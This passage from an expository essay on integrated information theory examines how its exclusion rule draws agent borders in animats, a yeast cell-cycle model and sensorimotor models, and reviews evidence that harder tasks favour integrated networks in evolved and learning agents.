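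Proponents could look for complexes at a coarser scale. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi note that a group of elements, treated as one unit over several time steps, can have uncertain outcomes because conditions outside it fluctuate. An animat's changing sensor input might create this uncertainty. At the scale of single elements and single time steps, however, the revision oddly implies that a small chance of error in every gate could make an animat worse at catching blocks while also turning part of it into an entity.

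The only conclusion about the two animats that holds under every version is that elements whose only feedback is to themselves never form a larger unit. Whether each of those elements is an entity by itself, and whether the recurrent pair is an entity, depends on the version and the amount of noise.

### Why the calculation stops at about a dozen elements

Researchers do these calculations with PyPhi, a free Python package that takes a network's TPM and current state and searches for complexes. Under IIT 3.0, the program has to evaluate every subset of the network as a candidate system and every one-way cut of each candidate. After each cut, it has to recalculate the causes and effects of every mechanism, over every set of elements that the mechanism might constrain.

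*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* estimates that a single candidate system of *n* elements requires roughly 12ⁿ comparisons between probability distributions, or about 21,000 for four elements and 430 million for eight. Each comparison also takes longer as the distributions get larger. According to Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, the overall running time grows in proportion to *n* × 53ⁿ, which limits practical analysis to about 10 to 12 elements.

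In their tests on 32 processor cores, finding the main complex took about one second for a ring of three elements, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. Analyzing just one state of each of the almost 6,000 animat networks for each version of the task would take under two hours at one second per network, but nearly two years at 2.75 hours per network. PyPhi has a shortcut that tries only the cuts separating a single element from the rest. This reduced the time for seven elements to about 38 minutes, but it can overestimate Φ because it may miss the weakest cut.

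Although each animat has eight elements, PyPhi has to analyse at most the four hidden ones, because it immediately rules out any set that isn't strongly connected.

Each cut takes less computation to evaluate in IIT 4.0, because system phi requires the probabilities of only one cause state and one effect state. But IIT 4.0 permits many more cuts, since a partition can have any number of parts and each part can lose its inputs, its outputs or both. For four elements, IIT 3.0 has 14 one-way cuts into two parts, while IIT 4.0 has 306 ways to divide the elements and label each part by which connections it loses. For eight elements the numbers are 254 and 681,867, although many of the labelled partitions sever the same connections. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes the computation this search requires as factorial in the number of elements. With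 factorial growth, going from eight elements to sixteen multiplies the computation by more than 500 million.

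## Where the agent's borders lie

An animat's network can contain several sets of elements with positive integrated information, and these sets can overlap. Two hidden elements may form an integrated pair and also belong to an integrated group of four. Deciding which set is the agent requires a further rule. Researchers who measure autonomy typically skip this step and set the boundary between system and environment in advance. Albantakis (2021) notes that Bertschinger and colleagues, who proposed one such measure, themselves discuss the problem of finding this boundary.

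Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the set with the most integrated information among overlapping sets counts as an entity, or complex. Sets that share no elements with it can still be complexes, so four hidden elements could form two separate pairs. The main complex is the one with the most integrated information in the whole network.

Albantakis and colleagues justify the rule as a way to avoid counting causes twice. If an element belonged to two overlapping entities, the difference it makes would count once for each. This argument is not very strong on its own, since a company can list the same worker under a team and a department without paying her twice. IIT's premise that every experience has borders is a better reason, but it applies only if the analysis includes experience.

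### The complex inside an animat

To show how exclusion works, Albantakis and colleagues consider a hypothetical animat with two sensors, four hidden elements (A, B, C and D) and two motors. In the state they analyse, both sensors are off, A and C are on, B and D are off, and the left motor is on. They calculate IIT 3.0's Φ for every subset.

Ruling out the sensors and motors leaves 11 sets of two or more hidden elements. A, B and C together have the highest Φ, 0.92, so they form the main complex. The set of all four hidden elements also has a positive Φ, but it is lower, so exclusion rules that set out.

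D is therefore outside the border for a different reason than the sensors and motors. D and the other hidden elements affect each other, since otherwise the set of four could not be integrated at all. But including D lowers Φ, probably because D is only weakly connected to the others, so cutting it off makes little difference.

The border also changes which causes and effects belong to the entity. In the network as a whole, six mechanisms have an irreducible cause and effect: the single hidden elements A, B, C, and D, and the pairs A with B and A with C. The complex has only four: A, B, C, and A with B. It excludes D because D is outside the border. It also excludes A with C, although both elements are inside, because their joint constraint is irreducible only when elements outside the border are included.

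So the entity is much smaller than the organism. It has three of this animat's eight elements, and in the recurrent animat of the 2017 essay it has just two, which Albantakis describes as a "brain" within the Markov Brain. This entity has no sensors or motors, which are part of its surroundings, like the falling block. The agent that IIT identifies is therefore not the whole system that catches the block.

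The elements that make up the entity can also change from moment to moment, because Φ depends on the network's state. In the fittest animat from the hardest version of the block-catching task, all three hidden elements form the complex in some states during the task, but only two do in others. If an entity is defined by its members, the animat contains different entities at different points in a single trial.

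### Borders in a model of the yeast cell cycle

The nine-protein yeast model that Marshall and colleagues analysed is a harder test of exclusion than a hypothetical animat, because other researchers had built the model to reproduce a real biological process. Each protein is either present or absent. It appears if activating signals from other proteins outweigh inhibiting ones, disappears if the inhibiting signals are stronger, and otherwise stays as it is. Two of the proteins have slightly adjusted thresholds. From its starting state, the model runs through a sequence of nine states that matches the phases of cell division.

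One protein, SK, signals to others but receives nothing back, so it cannot be part of an integrated set. In the last state of the sequence, the other eight proteins have a Φ of 0.431, the highest of any set. Marshall and colleagues kept the border around these eight for all eight states in which they could calculate Φ. The border depends on the network's state as well as its wiring. In a state outside the sequence, with only SK active, the one integrated set that stands out has six proteins.

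They also analysed a stripped-down version of the network, with just enough connections to reproduce the same sequence. Two proteins in it no longer send any signals, so the eight together have a Φ of zero. The largest set that can still be integrated has six proteins, and it stands out in only three of the eight states. As with the two animats, networks that do the same thing can have different borders. The extra connections in the full model do, however, make the cycle more likely to reach its proper end from an unusual starting state.

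Marshall and colleagues did not apply exclusion strictly. Besides the full set of eight, they report two smaller sets as local maxima, meaning that each has a higher Φ than similar sets. One has six proteins and a Φ of only 0.001. The other has three proteins and a Φ of 0.090. These are the same three proteins that make more starting states lead to the end of the cycle when an experimenter locks any one of them in its final state. Strict exclusion would discard this set because it lies inside the set of eight. Yet it seems to be a real functional unit, and Marshall and colleagues predict that knocking out all three genes in a living cell would have more effect than the separate knockouts would suggest. For biology, a list of nested sets may be more useful than a single set. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) reports that the model also has stable maxima at a coarser scale.

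The model covers only a small part of the cell and leaves out the membrane. Biologists usually take the membrane to be part of what makes a cell autonomous, but Marshall and colleagues allow that it might fall outside the causal border in a fuller model, as a favourable background condition. They would count it as strong evidence for their approach if the right components fell inside the border. But if the membrane fell outside, it would be unclear whether to revise the biologists' view or reject the measure.

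### How the analysis treats everything outside

Marshall and colleagues could not calculate Φ for the second state in the sequence because of how IIT 3.0 treats elements outside the candidate set. The analyst holds these elements in their current states when looking for both effects and causes. The analyst can then ask how the set's members constrain one another in the present circumstances.

Φ can be undefined when an outside element has just changed. SK is on at the start of the yeast sequence and off one step later, but by then its signal has altered the other proteins. If the analyst holds SK off, no earlier state of the other eight could have led to their present one, so that state has no cause within the set and Φ is undefined.

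IIT 4.0 still holds outside elements in their current states when calculating effects. For causes, it averages over their possible earlier states, weighted by their probability given the whole network's present state. In the yeast model, this would put all the weight on SK having been on, so the second state would have a cause among the eight proteins after all. The newer rule reflects what happened more accurately, but it still leaves out how the surroundings would respond to the set under analysis.

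### The loop through the body and the world

An animat's sensors and motors fall outside its complex partly because the researchers included only the animat's own elements in the network. When a motor moves the animat, the block's position relative to its body changes, and so does the next sensor reading. Adding elements to represent this position would create a loop from the hidden elements to the motors, through the world to the sensors and back to the hidden elements. A set containing all the elements in this loop could have a positive Φ. It is an open question whether that Φ would be higher than the Φ of the hidden elements alone. The 2014 analysis did not test this because none of its candidate sets included elements representing the world.

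A common complaint about exclusion is that it cuts an agent off from the body and world that make its behaviour possible. In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018) include the world in the network and use IIT 3.0 to find the agent's border. Their model has three units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Each unit takes one of two states, with probabilities that depend on the weighted sum of its inputs. S influences M, M influences E, and E influences S, all with a strength of 1, and each unit has a weaker connection to itself. M also influences S directly, with a strength that the researchers vary.

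Only the pair S and M and the full three-unit loop ever have a positive Φ. If the feedback from M to S is weak, the loop has the higher Φ, so the entity includes the environment. If the feedback is strong, M drives S much more than E does, and the border encloses only S and M. The researchers describe an agent with very strong feedback as practically blind to its environment. Exclusion therefore doesn't always separate an agent from its environment, and in this model it does so most clearly when the agent is least responsive. This is awkward for anyone who wants the border to pick out a capable agent.

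Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, ask the same question of infinitely large systems. They use similar two-state units but divide them into large regions, so that a region's average activity follows a simple equation. In their basic model, units in the agent region A influence one another with strength *r*, while units in the environment region E have no connections among themselves. Each region influences the other with strength *c*. The average activities *m* change as follows:

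*m*_A(*t*+1) = tanh( ½ (*r* *m*_A(*t*) + *c* *m*_E(*t*)) )

*m*_E(*t*+1) = tanh( *c* *m*_A(*t*) ).

The function tanh keeps each average between −1 and 1. If the connections are weak, both averages settle at zero. If the connections are strong enough, the units push one another towards the same state and the averages settle away from zero. The change occurs at a critical point, where *r* + *c*² = 2. Small disturbances have very large effects there, and integrated information grows without limit.

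Close to the critical point, the integrated information of the agent is proportional to *r* and that of the agent and environment together is proportional to *c*², with the same multiplier, so the larger of *r* and *c*² determines which unit is more integrated. If *c* is 0.8, the critical point is at *r* = 1.36, which is more than *c*² = 0.64, so the agent alone is more integrated. If *c* is 1.2, *r* is 0.56 and *c*² is 1.44, so the agent and environment together are more integrated. The switch happens at *c* = 1. Aguilera and Di Paolo found a similar switch when they gave the environment its own dynamics and split the agent into sensor and motor regions, though the agent alone was more integrated over a slightly wider range.

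These results use a modified version of mechanism-level phi that counts only effects and follows them over indefinitely many time steps. IIT 3.0 holds elements outside the candidate *system* fixed, but when it measures one mechanism within that system, it treats the system's remaining elements as random noise. Aguilera and Di Paolo's most important change is to let those remaining elements behave normally. Their longer paper, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018), shows that the noise can make integrated information rise sharply at points where the system isn't critical.

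Letting the environment run also helps answer the complaint about severed agents, because a signal can now leave the agent, pass through the environment and return, and still contribute to the agent's own integration. This is why the agent's critical point depends on *c* as well as *r*. We can therefore draw a border around an agent without treating its environment as fixed, although the result is no longer quite IIT.

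Defenders of exclusion can also reply that the border isn't meant to enclose everything an agent needs. A patient may depend on a ventilator, for example, without the ventilator being part of the patient. This is a fair point about dependence, but the animats and the world influence each other, and IIT uses mutual influence to decide what belongs to a system. By IIT's own standard, the animats' borders remain provisional until someone includes the world among the candidates. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, see fuzzy boundaries as a general obstacle to judging agency, especially where one information-processing system operates inside another, as in all living things.

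### When several sets tie

Exclusion needs a single highest value, but the calculation doesn't always produce one. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, by Jake Hanson and yeast-study co-author Sara Walker, traces part of the problem to how IIT 3.0 handles a mechanism that constrains several sets of elements. The theory keeps only the set for which the constraint is most irreducible. In the ABC example, A and B together have a phi of 0.5 for their effect on C, but only 0.25 for their effect on all three elements, so only the effect on C counts.

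If two such sets tie, the mechanism's phi is the same whichever one the analyst keeps, but the choice changes the cause-effect structure and how much a cut damages it. Hanson and Walker found that a system of one AND gate and one OR gate has 83 possible values of Φ. They also report that the possible values for published examples often include both zero and positive numbers. In such cases the definition doesn't determine whether a set is integrated, let alone whether it has more integrated information than an overlapping set.

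IIT 4.0 has more explicit rules for ties, including the rule about tied cuts, but the border may not be unique even when every set has a unique phi. Suppose A and C each copy B, B turns on if A or C is on, and all three are off. With C held off, B copies A, so A and B copy each other and have a system phi of 2 ibits. By symmetry, so do B and C. For all three elements together, several cuts tie for the smallest normalized loss, and the largest unnormalized loss among them is also 2 ibits.

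Three overlapping sets therefore share the highest value. The analyst could choose the largest, but exclusion gives no reason to prefer larger sets. Rejecting all three would leave the network without a complex, even though its elements influence one another.

The theory may well avoid this problem in brains, since ties like this require perfect symmetry, which arguably no physical system has. The problem is harder to avoid in animats, whose deterministic on-off gates make exact ties easy to produce. Breaking the tie can also have a surprisingly large effect. The table shows what happens in the same state if A occasionally takes the opposite state to the one it should copy.

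| Set | System phi with no errors (ibits) | System phi if A errs once in 1,000 steps (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.998 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0.998 |

B and C now form the complex, and A is outside it, even though A does exactly what C does in 999 steps out of 1,000. The two lower values fall by half because the error makes the loss from cutting A's input very slightly smaller than the loss from the other cuts. That cut no longer ties with any that sever more connections, so only its own loss counts.

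### Borders that move suddenly

Even without a tie, the border can jump when one set overtakes another. In the three-unit model that Aguilera and colleagues studied, this happens when the feedback from motor to sensor has a strength of about 1.1. At that strength, whether the border includes the environment depends on the states of the units. A tiny difference in connection strength, or a change in one unit's state, can therefore decide whether the environment belongs to the entity.

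Part of this suddenness comes from the exclusion rule rather than the network. The rule selects only the set with the highest Φ, so a small change in Φ can change which set is selected. An analyst can soften the effect by reporting the values for all the sets, as Marshall and colleagues did with their local maxima. This doesn't help in the network of A, B and C, where a one-in-a-thousand error halves phi.

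Aguilera and colleagues don't regard a moving border as a defect. They suggest that agency consists in a system's capacity to open and close its loops with the world, so that the border sometimes takes in part of the environment and sometimes doesn't. They measure this by

*𝒜* = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|,

where ΔΦ is the agent's Φ minus that of agent and environment together, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, both terms are 0.1 and *𝒜* is zero. If it alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the first term is 0.1 and the second is zero, so *𝒜* is 0.1. In the three-unit model, *𝒜* is above zero only in a narrow range around the feedback strength of 1.1.

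They also evolved agents with one sensor and one motor to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, and the light occasionally switched sides. Strong connections to the environment made this easy, because the agent could simply react. They report that when the task was harder, successful agents were close to a transition at which the agent's border moved back and forth.

Marshall and colleagues interpret borders in almost the opposite way, counting the yeast network as autonomous partly because its border stays in the same place throughout the cycle. The two views may suit different systems, since the yeast model gets its only outside input from SK, while the light-seeking agent constantly interacts with its environment. But *𝒜* doesn't measure what moves the border. It would be just as high if random changes in the environment caused every move, which would be a poor sign of agency. To show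 that an agent controls its own border, one would have to intervene separately on the agent's units and on the environment, and compare how often each intervention moves the border.

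## Evidence from evolved agents

Selection in the animat experiments depends only on performance, not on how the network is wired. If networks that contain a complex still become more common as a task gets harder, then either integration helps an animat do the task or it is correlated with something else that helps.

### Animats in a maze

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues looked for this connection in animats that had to cross a maze (*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, 2011). The maze consists of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. While an animat is in a doorway, one of its sensors is on if the next door is to the right. This signal disappears when the animat moves on, so the animat has to store that one bit to know which way to turn at the next wall.

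These animats have 12 elements: six sensors, four hidden elements and two motors. Their gates are slightly random, and other elements can take input from the motors. The researchers did 64 runs of 50,000 generations, with 300 animats per generation, and tested the evolved animats on new mazes. The best reached 88 per cent of the maximum fitness. A hand-written controller reached only 93 per cent because of the randomness in the gates.

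They measured integration with an older form of Φ. It starts from the effective information across a partition of the network *X* into parts *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on,

*EI* = Σ H(*P*ᵢ at *t* | *P*ᵢ at *t*+1) − H(*X* at *t* | *X* at *t*+1).

Each H is the uncertainty, in bits, about an earlier state given the later one. *EI* is high if the later state of the whole network gives much more information about its past than the later states of the parts give about theirs. Φ is the uncorrected *EI* of the weakest partition, which is the one with the lowest *EI* after correcting for the number and size of the parts.

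Across the 64 runs, the Φ of the main complex had a rank correlation of 0.94 with final fitness. The information that the sensors shared with the motors one step later had a correlation of only 0.63.

The first figure is impressive, but it is weak evidence of feedback. This version of Φ uses the states that the network happened to visit, and its partitions have no direction. In the earlier one-way pair, A turns on or off at random and B copies A. B's next state determines what A's present state must be, but neither element's next state carries information about its own present state. Taken separately, the two parts therefore leave 2 bits of uncertainty about the pair's present state. The whole leaves 1 bit, so Φ is 1 bit. Under IIT 4.0, the same pair has a value of zero. Edlund and colleagues also report that the main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and occasionally the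 memory element as well. In their best animat, that memory was a single hidden element with a self-loop.

The animats also fell into two groups by fitness. Every animat that scored above 70 per cent used the signal in the doorway, and nearly all of those below about 60 per cent didn't. If Φ had separated these groups but been unrelated to fitness within each, the rank correlation could have been at most 0.75. So Φ tracked more than this one ability, but the ability probably accounts for much of the result.

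Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations. The correlation, calculated in the same way, fell from 0.94 to 0.79. When they calculated it separately along each line of descent, it averaged 0.69, but the variance of 0.24 implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the relationship was strong in some lines and weak or absent in others.

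The researchers plotted Φ against fitness and found that each level of fitness had a minimum Φ, which rose with fitness. A correlation coefficient hides this pattern. There was no comparable maximum, so a network could have far more Φ than its score seemed to require. A nearly optimal network that the researchers designed by hand and named Einstein had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum. Correlations are high when an evolutionary line stays close to the minimum and low when it accumulates excess Φ, which carried no fitness penalty for these animats.

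Joshi and colleagues conclude that a given level of fitness requires a minimum level of complexity. That is too strong if it means that no simpler network could do as well, because the plot shows only networks that evolution found. They also found a similar minimum for the information shared between sensors and motors, which a purely feedforward network can have, so the minimum isn't specific to integration.

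Their control runs do show that high Φ depended on selection. In 64 runs, they selected for fitness for 45,000 generations and then chose parents at random. Before the switch, the highest fitness was 91 per cent and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. After 1,000 generations of random selection, the highest fitness was 0.03 per cent and the associated Φ was 0.12 bits. The animats' abilities disappeared at the same time, so the control can't show whether selection had been maintaining Φ itself or those abilities.

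### Four block-catching tasks

The block-catching experiment by Albantakis and colleagues is more directly relevant to feedback. They used a network with at most four hidden elements and analyzed it with IIT 3.0, whose one-way cuts exclude sensors and motors from any complex. They predicted that Φ and the number of concepts would both rise with the amount of memory a task requires.

Task 1 required the least memory, since one sensor reading can identify a large block. Tasks 2 and 3 required more, and Task 4 required the most, since the animat has to combine at least three readings. In Task 3 the animat has to catch blocks of sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3. An animat that catches only size 1 scores 75 per cent, so only a higher score shows that it has learned the harder distinction between size 4 and sizes 2 and 3.

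The table gives the results of the 50 runs for each task. The last column gives the rank correlation between fitness and the Φ of the main complex, averaged over the 50 lines of descent.

| Task | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Mean final fitness | Perfect lines at the end | Perfect lines with a complex | Best score without a complex | Correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
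| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 6 | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 16 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | 0 | 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | 0 | 89.8% | 0.50 |

In Task 1, six of the 13 perfect animats had a complex, and the other seven all had the same wiring, with two self-looping hidden elements. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect animats had a complex. The higher share in Task 2 may reflect a shift towards integration, but the numbers are small. If complexes were equally likely in both tasks, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.16).

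No line in Task 4 achieved a perfect score, but eight scored above 90 per cent, and all eight had a complex. The strength of this evidence depends on how common complexes were among all 50 lines. If nine lines in ten had one, there would be a 43 per cent chance that all eight would have one by chance alone. Albantakis and colleagues accept that four hidden elements without a complex might be able to solve the task, but they conclude that evolution strongly favours integrated networks in this task.

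The fittest animat in Task 4 got 125 of 128 trials right with three hidden elements, and its Φ averaged 1.13. While it follows a block to the right, its complex has five concepts, one for each element and one for each of two pairs. When both elements of one pair are on, the complex will stay in its present state, which also turns on the right motor, so an observer could read that pair's concept as "keep going right".

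The correlations support the prediction about memory, but in every task fitness correlated more strongly with the number of concepts in the whole network than with integration, measured by Φ. The number of concepts, which includes those that need no feedback between elements, had an average correlation with fitness of 0.38 in Task 1 and 0.71 in Task 4. Gaining mechanisms seems to matter more consistently than joining them into a complex.

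Albantakis and colleagues also found that the measures of the main complex had a significant positive correlation with fitness in 12 of 50 lines in Task 1 and 33 of 50 in Task 4. These counts need caution because successive animats on a line are close relatives, which is why Edlund and colleagues did not test significance along a line. Every line also starts with an unconnected animat that has a Φ of zero, so any feedback that appears while fitness is rising contributes to a positive correlation.

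Comparing the tasks at the end of evolution avoids this problem, since the lines are independent and all start from the same point. Over the last 3,000 generations, average Φ was significantly higher in Tasks 2, 3 and 4 than in Task 1 (p = 0.019, 0.011 and 0.004, respectively). The seven fittest Task 4 lines, whose average fitness roughly matched that of Task 1, had a higher Φ than the lines in any other task. This is the experiment's best evidence that harder tasks lead to more integration, although the Φ values depend on IIT 3.0.

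### The same world with a weaker body

Harder tasks differ from easier ones in other ways besides needing more memory, so Albantakis and colleagues kept the blocks of Task 1 and impaired the animat instead. They did another 50 runs for each impairment.

With one sensor disabled, an animat can no longer recognise a large block from a single reading. Average fitness fell to 82.8 per cent, but Φ rose significantly. Four lines reached 98.4 per cent fitness, and three of them had a complex. With one motor disabled, the animat can still recognise the block but has to coordinate its movements over several steps. Average fitness fell to 78.8 per cent, and Φ again rose significantly.

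These runs are a useful control because the blocks and the limit on hidden elements stayed the same. They suggest that integration depends more on how much an animat has to remember, given what its body can sense and do, than on the number of block sizes.

A third impairment, flipping each sensor's state 1 per cent of the time, gave a weaker result. The researchers expected the animats to compensate by evolving more integrated networks, but on average they did not. The 20 lines that coped best with the noise had more concepts than animats that evolved without it (p = 0.008), but their complexes were not significantly larger (p = 0.097) and did not contain significantly more concepts (p = 0.103).

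### Changing worlds and crowded rooms

If integrated networks have more mechanisms, they might adapt better when their environment changes. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) took animats that had solved a task perfectly within 30,000 generations and added blocks of new sizes to the task. The rules for the new blocks were congruent with the old rules, neutral, or reversed.

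After congruent changes, animats with integrated networks and many mechanisms lost less fitness than animats without a complex. They also recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. The one-page conference abstract gives no results for neutral or reversed rules, though a reversal would be the harder test of flexibility. The integrated animats also had more mechanisms, so the comparison can't show whether their advantage came from the feedback or from the number of mechanisms.

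In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats in groups*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) placed groups of identical animats in a two-room world. An animat gained a point for passing through the gate between the rooms and lost 0.075 points for each collision with another animat. The researchers ran 30 evolutions of 10,000 generations for each set-up, with groups of 1 to 72 animats. They measured reliability, the average score of the evolved animats across 21 group sizes.

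Animats that evolved alone scored well on their own but poorly in groups. They also had a significantly lower Φ than animats that evolved in groups of 36 or in groups whose size varied randomly. Most other differences in Φ between group sizes were not significant, because the values varied widely from run to run. Animats that evolved in groups of 36 without a penalty for collisions also had a low Φ. This suggests that having to respond to other animats, rather than their mere presence, leads to a higher Φ.

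In a 2018 study, the same research group found that fitness and reliability were correlated with the complexity of the network, but they estimated complexity from the wiring alone. In the 2020 results, however, animats with sensors on three sides mostly had a Φ of zero, yet they were fitter and more reliable than animats with the standard front sensors that evolved in groups of the same size. This agrees with the impaired-sensor runs in the block-catching world, because an animat that senses more needs to remember less. High Φ is therefore not a general sign of a capable or adaptable agent, since an animat may have a complex partly because its senses are poor.

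### Whether integration itself is an advantage

Albantakis and colleagues explain their results by the need to do more with few elements. Four hidden elements can have at most 15 mechanisms, and elements that influence one another can form joint mechanisms without the network adding any elements. A network that needs many functions but has few elements should therefore benefit from feedback.

So the advantage depends on the limit of four hidden elements. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network without a complex could solve any of the tasks if it had enough elements and time steps. Such a network might need many more than four hidden elements, which the experiment ruled out from the start. Real brains face limits too, since neurons and connections use energy and space. But the experiment didn't penalize animats for using elements, so it doesn't show that selection would favour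 compact networks if larger ones were allowed but penalized.

Fischer and colleagues raised the number of hidden elements from four to eight. Average fitness didn't improve, perhaps because there were more possible networks to search. They couldn't compare Φ, because the calculation was too demanding for networks of that size. It is therefore still untested in this set-up whether integration becomes less common as the limit on hidden elements rises.

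A second difficulty is that integration may be a by-product of having more elements and connections. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, prove that the Φ of *n* binary elements under IIT 3.0 cannot exceed

(2ⁿ − 1) × 3*n*²/4,

which is 9 for two elements, about 47 for three and 180 for four. The highest value in the block-catching animats was 4.125, so this ceiling did not directly constrain them. But it shows why high Φ requires a network with many elements and mechanisms, and harder tasks favour such networks anyway. With one hidden element, the best score was 92.2 per cent in Task 1 but only 75 per cent in Task 2.

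Of the 16 perfect animats in Task 2 that had a complex, eight had two hidden elements and eight had three. At least five of the six without a complex had two. So among perfect animats with two hidden elements, eight had a complex and five or six did not, which is not far from the even split in Task 1. Most of the apparent shift towards integration comes from animats with a third hidden element.

Integrated solutions were also more varied, which Albantakis and colleagues consider a separate advantage. The table shows the number of different perfect networks that appeared across all lines of descent.

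| Perfect animats | Different TPMs | Different behaviours | Different wiring diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, with a complex | 341 | 332 | 15 |
| Task 1, without a complex | 60 | 44 | 11 |
| Task 2, with a complex | 920 | 407 | 34 |
| Task 2, without a complex | 235 | 85 | 30 |

They infer that an integrated network can undergo more mutations without losing fitness. A population of such animats would be more diverse, and some of its members might already suit a new environment. But this variety could come from the number of inputs. An element with three binary inputs can have any of 256 gate functions, while one with four can have any of 65,536. A connection from another hidden element adds an input, so it creates many more possible networks whether or not integration is useful. Variety alone didn't make integrated solutions more common in Task 1, where slightly more of the perfect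 lines lacked a complex.

Another way to separate a cause from a by-product is to look at the order of events along a line. In one Task 1 line, fitness stayed at 87.5 per cent for more than 40,000 generations without a complex. A complex appeared at generation 51,712, and by the next sample, 512 generations later, fitness had reached 100 per cent. In another line, an early complex disappeared at generation 13,824, and fitness jumped. Feedback may have helped in the first case and hindered in the second, but two lines chosen as illustrations are not enough to show which is typical.

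The existing controls address some of these doubts. Random selection shows that complex wiring doesn't persist without selection for fitness, unconnected ancestors rule out feedback left over from the starting networks, and the impaired bodies separate the effect of memory demand from that of the choice of blocks. Fischer and colleagues also compared networks that had four hidden elements and no feedback from the motors with networks that had two hidden elements and two motors that could send signals back. Both had four elements available for memory, but the networks with motor feedback evolved higher fitness and higher Φ. However, motor feedback also carries information about how the animat has just moved, which the researchers suggest could explain the benefit.

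Researchers could test the argument from economy more directly by forbidding loops between hidden elements, while still allowing self-loops and keeping the number of elements and inputs the same. If these animats did worse than unrestricted ones in Task 4, and the gap closed as the limit on hidden elements rose, that would support the argument. They could use much larger networks than the ones studied so far, because checking for loops requires only the wiring diagram, not a calculation of Φ.

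## Evidence from learning agents

An animat's gates stay the same throughout its trials, so the evolution experiments can't show whether integration also rises when a single agent learns. Several studies have measured some form of integration in learning agents, but they rarely use IIT's own phi, so their results can't be applied directly to complexes.

### How the body affects the controller

In *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, Langer and Ay (2021) first studied the role of the body, without any learning. They simulated a two-wheeled robot that has to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each of its two sensors is on when a wall is within range, and Langer and Ay varied that range from 0.5 to 2.75 units. The controller has two nodes, which receive input from the sensors and from each other. The sensors also connect directly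 to the motors, so the robot can react to a wall without using the controller.

The researchers calculated these robots' behaviour rather than training them. For each sensor length, they recorded random driving, then found the behaviour that gave the best chance of surviving the next two moves. Because the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, they ran it from 100 random starting points.

They measured integration with a formula of their own. For controller nodes C₁ and C₂, each time step contributes

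Φ_T = I(C₁′ : C₂ | C₁, S) + I(C₂′ : C₁ | C₂, S).

Here I is shared information in bits, the prime marks the next time step, and S is the sensor state that the controller reads. The first term is the information that C₂'s present state gives about C₁'s next state when C₁'s present state and S are already known. Unlike IIT's phi, Φ_T depends on how often each state occurs and can be positive without feedback. For example, the one-way pair has a Φ_T of 1 bit, although its system phi is zero.

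The body's contribution, called morphological computation, is I(S′ : S | A), the information that the present sensor state S gives about the next sensor state S′ once the action A is known.

As the sensors got longer, morphological computation rose and Φ_T fell. Langer and Ay conclude that an agent needs less integration in its controller if it can rely more on its body's interaction with the world. That would fit the result from the two-room world, where animats with sensors on three sides mostly had a Φ of zero.

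Their other results suggest that "needs" is too strong. The robots survived best with sensors 1.25 to 2.25 units long. With longer sensors they did worse, but Φ_T kept falling. Φ_T was highest at 0.5 units, where the controller had almost no influence on the motors. The same opposing trends appeared in robots whose controllers had no connection to the motors. Such a controller does nothing that a better body could take over, so something else must explain the fall in Φ_T. The measure itself may be the cause, since longer sensors change how often each sensor state occurs.

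### Learning to avoid the walls

The robots in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (Langer and Ay, 2022) learn while they drive. A robot that touches a wall gets stuck and can only turn on the spot until neither sensor detects a wall. Its success rate is the share of 20,000 time steps in which it isn't stuck.

Some robots plan with an ideal model of their world, meaning accurate running statistics of what they have sensed and done. Others must learn an internal model that predicts the next sensor state from the action and the controller's state. The researchers also built a version of each kind without connections between the two controller nodes. In these versions, each node still feeds back to itself, much like the hidden elements of the essay's "feedforward" animat, and Φ_T is always zero. The researchers tested 1,000 robots of each type at each of seven sensor lengths.

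| Type of robot | Mean success rate with connected nodes | Mean success rate with separate nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal model of the world | 33.83% | 33.69% |
| Internal model that it has to learn | 15.21% | 8.01% |

Separating the nodes made almost no difference to robots with an ideal model. But robots that had to learn a model did barely better with separate nodes than robots that moved at random, which succeeded 7.95 per cent of the time. The best third of the learners with connected nodes scored above 16.8 per cent, compared with only 2.1 per cent of those with separate nodes (about 150 out of 7,000).

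This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the wiring. But removing both connections breaks the loop between the nodes and also takes an input away from each one. Keeping a connection in only one direction would help distinguish these effects, since one node would still receive input from the other without any feedback.

The design also makes the controller unusually important for the learners. Their internal model doesn't read the sensors directly, so it gets information about the present sensor state only through the controller or the action. The sensor state has three binary variables (the two sensors and whether the body is touching a wall), but the controller has only two.

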